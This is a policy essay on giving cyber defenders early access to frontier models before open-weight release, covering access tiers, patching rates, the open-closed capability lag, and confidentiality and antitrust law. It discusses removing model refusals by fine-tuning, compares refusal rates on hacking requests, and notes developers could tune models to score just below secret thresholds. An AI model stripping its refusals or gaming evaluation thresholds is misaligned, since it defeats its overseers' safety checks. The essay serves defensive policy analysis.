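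| Findings only | Install the patches and act on the alerts | Details of the flaws found so far | No, but the model stays private |

Giving defenders the weights defeats the purpose of most early-access windows. If 100 recipients each have a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights (q), a leak before the planned release date is more likely than not, and it would amount to an early public release.

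Hosting suits a model whose weights are still secret because the developer loses nothing permanently when a recipient is careless. Anthropic logs how most participants in its program use the model and requires extra login checks. Its higher tiers add background checks and device controls. These measures lower q and reduce the damage from each leak, so a developer can admit far more defenders than it could trust with the weights.

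Sharing only findings is safer still. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the danger is greatest when a user can steer a model directly. It therefore lets security firms build Mythos 5 into products that return a patch or an alert and don't let the customer ask for an attack. It also approves managed services, in which a security firm's staff operate the model and send the client a report they have reviewed. OpenAI permits similar arrangements, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* lists Accenture, IBM and Cisco among the companies that can use its models in work for clients.

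For a rural hospital, this is probably the best form of early access, because it requires no AI specialist or background checks. But the hospital depends on the firm to look in the right places. For example, a product that checks source code won't detect that someone has connected an old scanner to the internet.

Hosted access can't show defenders everything that attackers will be able to do once the weights are published. Most importantly, attackers can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how large a difference refusals can make. The company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of a set of advanced hacking requests. Removing the outer filters for Daybreak Blue users raised this only to 2 percent, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less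 and to be better at some hacking tasks, completed 95 percent.

A security firm testing a hospital's defenses with the first version might conclude that the model could not carry out an attack when it had only refused to. A developer about to publish weights should therefore host a second version with the refusals removed, at least for carefully vetted defenders. Even that version would only approximate what an attacker could do with the published model, since the attacker could train it on a private collection of attack code, connect it to other tools and run it unmonitored for months. Measuring that potential is better left to a few official testers such as CAISI and AISI, both of which had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber for evaluation.

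Hosting also doesn't work for defenders whose systems have no internet connection, as in some power plants, or who aren't allowed to send their code to an outside company. For them, a sealed copy of the model on a machine the developer controls might be worth the added risk.

### Does early access favor large firms?

Early access has commercial value as well as security value. By June 2026, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and two AI companies were in effect deciding which security firms could offer the newest capabilities. Nearly all of Glasswing's named launch partners were large corporations. The Aspen proposal also raises the concern that such programs put competitors outside them at a disadvantage.

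The argument for giving large firms the model first is that other organizations run their software. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, even a small clinic benefits as soon as it installs the update. That justifies giving Microsoft the model before the clinic, but it doesn't justify giving it to one security vendor but not a smaller rival that serves clinics.

Companies outside the program may also gain indirectly. Mosk found that independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, reported about half as many flaws in the code of firms with access and more in other firms' code. The researchers seem to have looked elsewhere once the easier flaws were gone from the big companies' products. This probably helps mid-sized companies that pay rewards more than it helps a town's water department.

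OpenAI answers the charge of favoritism by admitting anyone who passes a published test. Tests are fairer than private invitations, but they can exclude capable defenders who lack the required credentials. To enter Anthropic's middle tier, an in-house testing team must show evidence such as a recognized security certificate or a paid reward program that has run for at least a year. Anthropic's requirements are easier for small testing firms, which can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about their services and proof of recent work. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier.

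Subsidies lower the cost for defenders, but the companies set the terms. OpenAI's $1 billion is credit for its own products, which it expects recipients to use within six months (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*). Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security also consists of credits. A utility that builds its defenses around one of these models may have to start paying for it in the spring.

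Firms given early access to an open-weight model lose their advantage on the day of publication, when everyone gets the same model. This largely answers the complaint that early access is unfair to commercial rivals. It is less reassuring for defenders left out of the program, because a hospital among them starts its repairs on the same day that attackers start looking for vulnerabilities.

### Foreign governments as recipients

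Anthropic and OpenAI have both given early or restricted access to bodies outside the United States. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos Preview (cited in SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that Project Glasswing's new members came from countries friendly to the United States, including Canada, Germany, India and Japan (cited in Glenbrook, *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*). OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI in November, according to Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026).

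The argument for including allies is that different countries use the same software. A German hospital may use the same scanner as an American one, and Ee and Kraprayoon note that many organizations that the whole internet depends on are outside the United States. Allied agencies can also reach operators that a US company has never heard of.

The argument against giving foreign governments early access is that governments attack computers as well as defend them. An agency that finds a flaw with the model might keep it for spying instead of reporting it, and sharing the model more widely makes it easier to steal. The same objection applies to the NSA, so it supports strict rules for all intelligence agencies more than it supports a ban on foreign governments. Microsoft's response to suspected leaks from its early-warning program suggests a narrower test of whether a country's law forces recipients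 to disclose flaws to the state.

Anthropic and the US government soon clashed over foreign access. In June, ten days after Anthropic announced Glasswing members in more than 15 countries, the Commerce Department issued an export order on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, that made no exception for allies. US officials now take part in Anthropic's review of every applicant for its top tier, including any foreign team that wants to test its own country's power grid with the least restricted models.

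Leaving countries out also has drawbacks. Mosk concludes that Glasswing opened a gap in software security between companies in different countries. Some of the harm from that gap reaches people elsewhere who use products made in China or Russia. A developer could reduce the gap by searching those products for flaws itself and reporting them to the makers, without giving anyone in those countries access to the model.

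## How much protection can a few weeks buy?

For a defender window to protect anyone by the release date, defenders have to find a flaw with the model, the software's maker has to fix it, and everyone who runs the software has to install the fix. The losses at each step multiply. Let N be the number of flaws the model can find, d the share that defenders find during the window, f the share of those that makers fix, and i the share of affected machines that get the fix. Then

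flaws closed by release = N × d × f × i.

A fix that reaches half the affected machines counts as half a closed flaw. The formula leaves out repairs finished after release, even though an early start speeds those up too.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a new open-weight model can find 1,000 flaws in software that hospitals, banks and utilities use, and defenders get it 30 days early. They use it to find 600 of the flaws. Software makers fix 150 of those, and users install the fixes. The other 850 flaws are still open when anyone can download the model.

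This assumes that nobody had searched the software before. If defenders had already found 700 of the flaws with earlier closed models, the window could help only with the remaining 300. Defenders would find 180 of those, and 45 would be closed by release.

| | Closed if all 1,000 flaws are new | Closed if only 300 are new |
|---|---|---|
| The example as it stands | 150 | 45 |
| Defenders find every flaw | 250 | 75 |
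| Makers and users repair everything that defenders find | 600 | 180 |

Most of the possible gain is in repair. The rates for the steps multiply, so a 10 percent relative improvement in finding helps exactly as much as the same improvement in repair. But finding starts at 60 percent and can't double, while repair starts at 25 percent and could quadruple.

Suppose users are already protected against half of the 700 older flaws when the window opens, leaving 350 that defenders know about but nobody has finished fixing. Fixing about one in eight of those would protect users as much as the whole search for new flaws, and defenders would need only a warning that the new model is coming, not access to it. Access could still help them decide where to start, because they could ask the model to build a working attack on each known flaw and begin with those where it succeeds.

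### From a possible flaw to a fix

Finding software vulnerabilities has become much easier. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic describes people's capacity to check the results as the bottleneck.

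Anthropic's public record of its own search for flaws gives the best available figures on what happens after a flaw is reported. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, of which maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629, or 12 percent of those reported. The share fixed had been 6 percent on May 22, when Openwall (2026) recorded 97 fixes for 1,596 reports.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, gives a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, it counted only 217 marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. The two counts are compatible because, as Cornelißen (2026) explains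 in *Glasswing*, the 217 are the part of the 629 that the ledger already labels "fixed".

The 12 percent figure probably understates the share of real flaws that get repaired. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between September 8 and November 2, which left many maintainers little time to respond. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, and some of those describe flaws that don't exist. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity. They had not yet assessed the other nine.

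Companies in Project Glasswing also fix flaws in their own products, and this ledger doesn't count those fixes. In May, Anthropic said that Palo Alto Networks' latest release included more than five times as many patches as usual. Without knowing how many flaws the company found, nobody can calculate what share it fixed.

Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. VulnCheck also argued from this increase that slow repair was letting other people find the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase isn't evidence of how quickly outsiders, including attackers, rediscover a flaw.

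More careful checking may raise the share of reported flaws that maintainers fix. Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a small program that verifies each finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent. That is an average of eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's seven or eight. But the projects and the age of the reports may differ from Anthropic's, and Cornelißen is describing his own program.

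Having AI write the patches is a less reliable shortcut. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few patches passed. The models often blocked one way to exploit a flaw but missed another, or added code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases can't show how models do on routine bugs, and newer models may do better. But a software maker that wants to fix hundreds of flaws in a month still needs engineers who know the code.

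The number of flaws found and the share fixed also affect each other. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because handling them privately took too much of its maintainers' time. If maintainers can fix 150 flaws a month, sending them 900 reports instead of 600 would not get more flaws fixed, but would give them more to sort.

### From a fix to a protected hospital

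A patch protects a system only after it is installed, and several large datasets show how long that takes. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data are from February 2026, before the surge in AI-found flaws.

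Patching looks faster in other measurements. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analyzed more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys. In 2025, 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA added the flaw to its list of those under attack, up from 27 percent in 2024. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on that list, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. If a hospital patches 95 of 100 computers, Qualys counts 95 closed cases, but Verizon doesn't count the flaw as fully fixed.

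Moody's 107 days is the most relevant figure for an access window, because defenders would mostly be reporting flaws that nobody had attacked yet. If machines receive a fix at a steady rate, with half of those still unpatched getting it every 107 days, about 18 percent would have it after 30 days. If defenders find the flaw on day 10 of a 30-day window and the software's maker releases a patch on day 20, about 6 percent of machines would have the patch when the weights are published ten days later. The 25 percent in the worked example is therefore generous for hospital equipment. It may be too low for a browser that updates itself, or for an online service whose maker also runs it and can repair every copy at once.

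Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, so a patch released on day 20 also exposes anyone who can't install it quickly, even while the new model is still private.

### A hundred thousand flaws, and the few that attackers use

The repairs from a window would join a fast-growing queue. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. By Google's count, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The 600 flaws in the worked example would add about 6 percent to a monthly total like August's.

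Security teams have been doing more work but still falling behind. Abbasi reports that organizations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, while the number of cases involving flaws on CISA's list rose by 78 percent. A period of early access that only produced more findings would add to the backlog.

But attackers use few of these flaws, about 1.4 percent according to VulnCheck, and that share has stayed about the same while the total number of flaws has doubled. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) likewise finds that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws with serious effects. In the example, attackers would use 14 of the 1,000 flaws. Defenders who close 150 flaws at random would close about two of those 14, while defenders who choose perfectly would close all 14 and could still close 136 others.

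Models' severity ratings are a poor guide to which flaws defenders should fix first. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as critical or high-severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Defenders can judge better by asking whether the affected system faces the internet and what an attacker could reach from it. The number of flaws fixed is therefore a weak measure of an early-access window's success. Fixing 20 flaws in firewalls during a short window might prevent more harm than fixing 200 in desktop programs during a long one.

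### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders' knowledge of the flaws a new model can find depends largely on how long they have had an equally capable model. AISI measured this lead in July 2026 by matching each open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar performance. On 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or analyzing an unfamiliar program, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. These two comparisons give the estimate of four to seven months.

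AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders. On the other hand, the testers didn't try to get the best performance from the open models, so AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them.

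The lag had narrowed since 2025, but later evidence doesn't settle whether it is still shrinking. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 just before its weights came out and found it well below the newest closed models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it still beat GLM-5.2. This fits a lag of several months, since a model can match last winter's best and still be far behind this summer's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a later model, six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. That is at the long end of AISI's range, but the two groups use different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

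A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, with a lag of four to seven months, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones.

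### Months of preparation, for those who use them

The lag, which AISI calls "preparation time", is the best argument that a formal window would add little. If defenders have had an equally capable closed model for four to seven months, another 30 days lengthens their preparation by only 14 to 25 percent. Defenders can also use closed models to anticipate what open-weight models will be able to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. GPT-6 Astra reached its first approved users in early September. If the lag holds, an open-weight model could do the same between January and April 2027, and defenders can start preparing now.

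One reply is that this preparation time is getting shorter. The newsletter Import AI (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, drew that conclusion from AISI's results. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in how they compare with open ones, but AISI's own figures support the conclusion, at least up to July. AISI also warned that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open models might make that jump late, or all at once.

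The stronger reply is that many defenders never use the lag. AISI measures the lag from a closed model's release, but CISA waited about two months for full access to Mythos Preview, so a four-month lag would have left it about two months to use the model. A hospital outside Project Glasswing had no access to the model.

A window for an open-weight model therefore helps most the defenders who couldn't use the closed ones. For software that a large company has been searching for months, the 70 percent in the worked example may be too low, and the window would then close even fewer than 45 flaws. For a small supplier of hospital equipment that has never run such a search, all 1,000 flaws might be new. But the supplier would probably also have few engineers, so it would find more flaws in 30 days than it could repair. Giving it access without people to help would improve its ability to find flaws,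 when its main limit is repairing them.

### What the wait costs

A window hurts honest users, who have to wait for the model, and may also put the developer at a disadvantage to its rivals. AISI found that tasks costing $15.17 with Opus 4.6 cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2, at advertised prices. A security team with 1,000 such tasks would save about $9,000 by using the open model, so while it waits it must either pay more or put off the work. Some users can't use a closed model instead, because they aren't allowed to send their data to another company.

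These users keep the open models they already have, but if every open-weight release waited 30 days, they would get each improvement a month later. By AISI's February estimate of the rate of progress, the longest cyber tasks their best open model could handle would then be about 14 percent shorter than without the wait. That is a modest loss for most people, but it recurs with every release, including those of models that pose no new danger.

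Defenders without early access have to wait for the model until its weights are published. They can install any updates that result from others' early access, but a hospital that takes three months to do so will still be vulnerable on day 30, when attackers will have the model as well as the patch to study.

### Dangers other than hacking

By the same multiplication, a few weeks would give almost no protection against biological weapons. According to AISI, models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Outside testers might find every dangerous thing a new model can do within the window, but the share repaired would be close to zero because human bodies can't be patched like software.

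Fraud is more like hacking, because banks can change their procedures. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. This is a single case from the company that sells the model, but it shows the kind of check a bank could test during an early-access window. Staff could use the new model to imitate customers and see which imitations get past the bank's controls. They could then start calling customers back on a known number before moving large sums. A bank can introduce this rule within weeks, and it works whichever model the criminal uses.

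It is much less clear how much warning closed models give about these other dangers. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities, and its estimated lag of four to eight months is for general performance. An open-weight model might trail closed models by half a year at hacking but by much less at writing a convincing message from a customer.

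## How is shared information kept secret, and who is legally protected?

During an access window, a developer lets outsiders see its unreleased model, safety tests and launch plans. The outsiders then create new secrets, especially the flaws they find in other people's software. Congress did not write the main US confidentiality laws with AI models in mind, and they protect some of this information much better than the rest.

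| What is shared | Who could misuse it | Best available US protection |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A rival or a foreign spy could copy the model | Trade secret law, until the developer publishes |
| Hosted access | An insider could attack someone with the model; an intelligence agency could use it to find flaws to exploit | The terms of the access agreement |
| Test results | A regulator or a litigant could use them to show that the developer knew of a danger | The trade secrets exemption for the developer's own tests, classification for the NSA's |
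| Flaws in other companies' software | Criminals and spies could exploit them before a fix | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 |
| Release dates and lists of partners | Rivals could time their launches; attackers could pick the weakest partner | The trade secrets exemption |

The weights stop being secret on the day of release, but other shared information can stay sensitive for longer. For example, a report on how the model broke into a hospital's network helps attackers for as long as other hospitals run similar networks.

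### What a records request can reach

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a rival company, ask a federal agency for its records. The agency can withhold records that fall under any of nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else.

This exemption became much stronger in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in from food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court dropped that requirement. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether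 the promise is necessary.

Developers guard unreleased weights closely, and the June 2026 order calls for nondisclosure rules, so the weights and a developer's own test reports should meet the *Argus Leader* standard. An agency with only hosted access has no copy of the weights to release.

The exemption fits the government's own test results less well. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld an order that the Federal Reserve give Bloomberg details of its emergency loans, because the Fed had generated the information itself rather than obtaining it from the banks. A court might treat CAISI's findings about a model the same way, except where they repeat information the developer supplied. The NSA's results are better protected from disclosure, because Exemption 1 covers properly classified material and the June order makes the benchmark classified.

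### Officials who leak

FOIA's exemptions let an agency withhold a record, but they don't punish an official who leaks it. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison.

The Act generally doesn't apply to outside contractors, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that companies can't sue under it. A company that learns in time that the government plans to disclose its information can ask a court to stop it. After a disclosure, the company may be able to claim compensation, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing trade secrets the government had promised to protect can amount to taking property.

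Compensation is a better remedy for a pesticide maker like Monsanto than for the developer of an open-weight model. If a contractor leaks weights that the developer was going to give away two weeks later, the developer loses little. The leak mainly harms hospitals that needed those two weeks for repairs, and they would probably have no legal claim. A written agreement that binds contractors and requires access logs would help the hospitals more than a lawsuit would. Pillsbury advises companies to check such protections before they share anything sensitive.

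### Two laws for reporting flaws

Suppose a water utility uses an unreleased model to test its own systems and finds that an outsider could open one of its valves. The utility can report this to CISA under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which Congress created in 2002. If CISA accepts the report, the public can't get it through federal or state records laws, regulators can't use it against the utility, and nobody can use it directly in a civil suit if the utility submitted it in good faith.

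The program works well for the utility but poorly for the developer. It covers information about the security of infrastructure, and a general-purpose model is not infrastructure. The information also has to be submitted to CISA, so a developer that sends its test results to the NSA or CAISI gets no protection from it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", though it is separate from the agency CISA) is broader. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of security flaws, and "defensive measures" against them. Companies may share these with each other and with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists the protections they get in return, including exemption from federal and state disclosure laws and protection from antitrust claims and lawsuits over the sharing.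 The U.S. Code allows federal agencies to keep or use the information only for purposes the Act permits, but those purposes go beyond cybersecurity and include prosecuting espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

This covers most of what defenders would find during a window, but not the weights or the launch plans. A general finding that a model is good at hacking may not count as an indicator either. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, and that its definitions don't explicitly include industrial control systems or the devices that connect networks. Those are among the systems that water plants and power grids most need to repair.

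Protection from lawsuits also depends on how a company sends its report to the government. The Act specifies the channels, which run mainly through the Department of Homeland Security. The June order created a separate clearinghouse, now called GOLD EAGLE, which the Treasury leads. The clearinghouse's terms of participation are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether reports sent to it qualify for the protection.

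### A law that expires on December 11

GOLD EAGLE depends on the 2015 Act. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's AI records, quotes a senior official in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) as saying that without the law "this effort is fundamentally challenged." Congress let the law expire on September 30, 2025, restored it about six weeks later, and has since kept it in force through short extensions. The latest, part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

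In early November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the information sharing law for ten years in the annual defense bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill included a ten-year renewal and the Senate version did not. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. He wants any long renewal to come with limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. The Trump administration wants a renewal without conditions.

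A lapse would affect any window that was open at the time. It would not expose old reports, because the Act continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force. If Congress did nothing, a security firm that reported a flaw on December 10 would have the Act's protection, but one that reported a similar flaw on December 14 would not. The second firm could still send the flaw to its maker, as researchers did for decades before 2015, but its lawyers might want to review the report first. A few days of legal review for each flaw would be a serious loss in a 30-day window.

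### Article 78 in Europe

Most of the EU's protection comes from Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. The article expressly covers trade secrets and source code, and the Act extends it to what developers of general-purpose models submit. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

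US law has no general equivalent to those limits on collecting and keeping data. Europe needs them more, because the Commission can demand a model's weights, while the US framework is voluntary. The rule on deletion suits an access window particularly well, because if a testing agency erases its copy of the weights after a month, spies have one less place to steal them from.

European secrecy is also weaker because the EU's law on public access to documents requires officials to release commercially sensitive material if there is an overriding public interest in doing so. FOIA's Exemption 4 has no such test. Courts rarely find an overriding interest, but a journalist could argue that hospitals deserve to know about a dangerous model. Article 78 also allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission to share confidential material with regulators outside the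 EU that have agreed to protect it.

### What a subpoena can reach

Confidentiality laws restrict the agency that receives a document, but the developer still has its own copy. Another agency can demand that copy directly.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can seek safety information directly from AI companies. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. There is no public sign that the FTC used anything the companies had submitted for pre-release review, and it didn't need to. If a company had told CAISI in August that its safeguards failed a test,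 the FTC could ask the company for the same test results in October and compare them with what the company had told its customers.

Someone suing the developer can also seek this information through the courts, which can order a company to produce relevant documents whether or not FOIA would exempt them. A memo from a developer's lawyers about the risks of a release is normally privileged, which protects it from such orders, but most federal appeals courts hold that a company loses the privilege by giving the document to the government. The 2015 Act preserves the privilege for threat indicators, but no law preserves it for a wider assessment of a model.

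In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress gave stronger protection to another kind of report, which certain companies must send to CISA when they are hacked. Litigants can't use such a report as evidence, and regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they got only from the report. Anyone can still use the underlying facts if they can establish them another way. A similar rule for pre-release tests would make developers more candid. It would do little harm to a hospital that later sued, as long as the court could still obtain the developer's original test records.

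### When rivals agree on a date

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers that separately offer their models to the government and wait 30 days have made no agreement. If they promise each other to hold back their weights until defenders are ready, they may violate the Act, even if their motives are good. In 1978, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to keep buildings safe, but the Supreme Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

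Officials could cause similar trouble by telling one company when another plans to launch. If both then adjust their dates, a plaintiff could argue that they coordinated through the government. An official's informal request doesn't excuse the companies.

The antitrust protection in the 2015 Act lets rivals share details of a flaw, but it does not extend to exchanges of customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", which seems to include release dates. Companies could instead use the Defense Production Act, which gives them an antitrust defense when they carry out a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government, if the attorney general finds that no option less harmful to competition would work. Such an agreement takes time to arrange, so officials would have to set it up long before a particular model was ready.

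### A developer who was warned

Suppose testers tell a developer that its model can break into hospital networks and disable their backups. The developer publishes the weights anyway, and a criminal uses the model to do this to a hospital. If the hospital sues for negligence, it has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. The warning makes foreseeability much easier to prove, and could lead a jury to add punitive damages.

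The developer would answer that the criminal caused the harm and could have used other models to do the same thing. American courts haven't settled how these arguments apply to published weights. The confidentiality laws don't settle it either, because they protect sharing information but not the later decision to publish.

This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against testing, because a developer that doesn't ask for a test won't receive a warning. But the advice is risky, because a jury may also blame a company that turned down a free test its competitors accepted. Refusing looks worse as more developers take part.

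A clean result would help the developer show that it took care, but it would not bar a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked many state claims over a heart catheter because the device had passed the government's full approval process and the statute overrode conflicting state requirements. A consultation ends without an approval, so it does not give developers that protection. Developers who worry about lawsuits might therefore prefer a licence if Congress attached the same protection to it.

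### The agency that tests models and hacks computers

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive systems and breaks into foreign ones. A flaw in widely used software matters to both jobs. The agency can report the flaw so that the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to spy, which leaves others who run the software, such as hospitals, exposed.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a secretariat, which alerts the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the proposal to disclose or withhold it. If they disagree, they have another seven to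 reach a consensus, and if they can't, a board decides by majority vote. The board includes intelligence and defense agencies and the departments of Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security. If the decision is to disclose, the government should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If the flaw is kept secret, the board reviews it every year.

Under this timetable, an agreed disclosure could take 13 business days (about two and a half weeks) to reach the maker, which is more than half of a 30-day window. A disputed disclosure would probably take most of the window.

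The charter makes the NSA the secretariat, so the agency with perhaps the strongest interest in keeping flaws secret also runs the process. An unclassified summary for fiscal year 2023 reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws. The summary omitted the number kept secret, so outsiders can't judge the balance between disclosure and secrecy.

A software flaw that a government keeps secret can still leak and be used in attacks. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool that exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. The thieves published EternalBlue in April. In May, other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

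A powerful model makes this problem more serious because testing it could reveal many such flaws at once. While measuring how well the model hacks, the NSA may find weaknesses in ordinary software. It will also learn whether the model can find the flaws it already keeps secret, and so which ones it will lose when everyone has the weights. That gives it a reason to want a longer review, or to use those flaws before the weights are published.

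There is still a good argument for involving the NSA, since few others can judge whether a model performs at the level of a national hacking team. The UK gives much of this testing to AISI, which is not part of its signals intelligence agency. If the NSA stays in charge of the US benchmark, a developer could require it, as a condition of access, to report every flaw it finds with the model to the software's maker. The agreement would need careful wording, because the 2017 charter recognizes that agreements with private partners may restrict disclosure. A broad nondisclosure clause meant to protect the developer could keep flaws from the companies that have to fix them.

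### Secret submissions and secret rules

A government can publish the rules for developers' submissions while keeping the submissions themselves confidential. The EU does this, with a public regulation on how the Commission may examine a model. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process also has a public charter, although the security flaws it deals with are among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

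The White House also kept the rules in its August framework secret. An official defended this on August 3 by arguing that the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that people gave two other reasons for the secrecy, national security and the fact that the document was still evolving.

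National security is a good reason to keep the threshold secret, because a developer who knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. It is a weaker reason to hide how a company applies or what officials may do with its model. A document that will change can still be published with a date and version number, as Project Zero's disclosure policy is.

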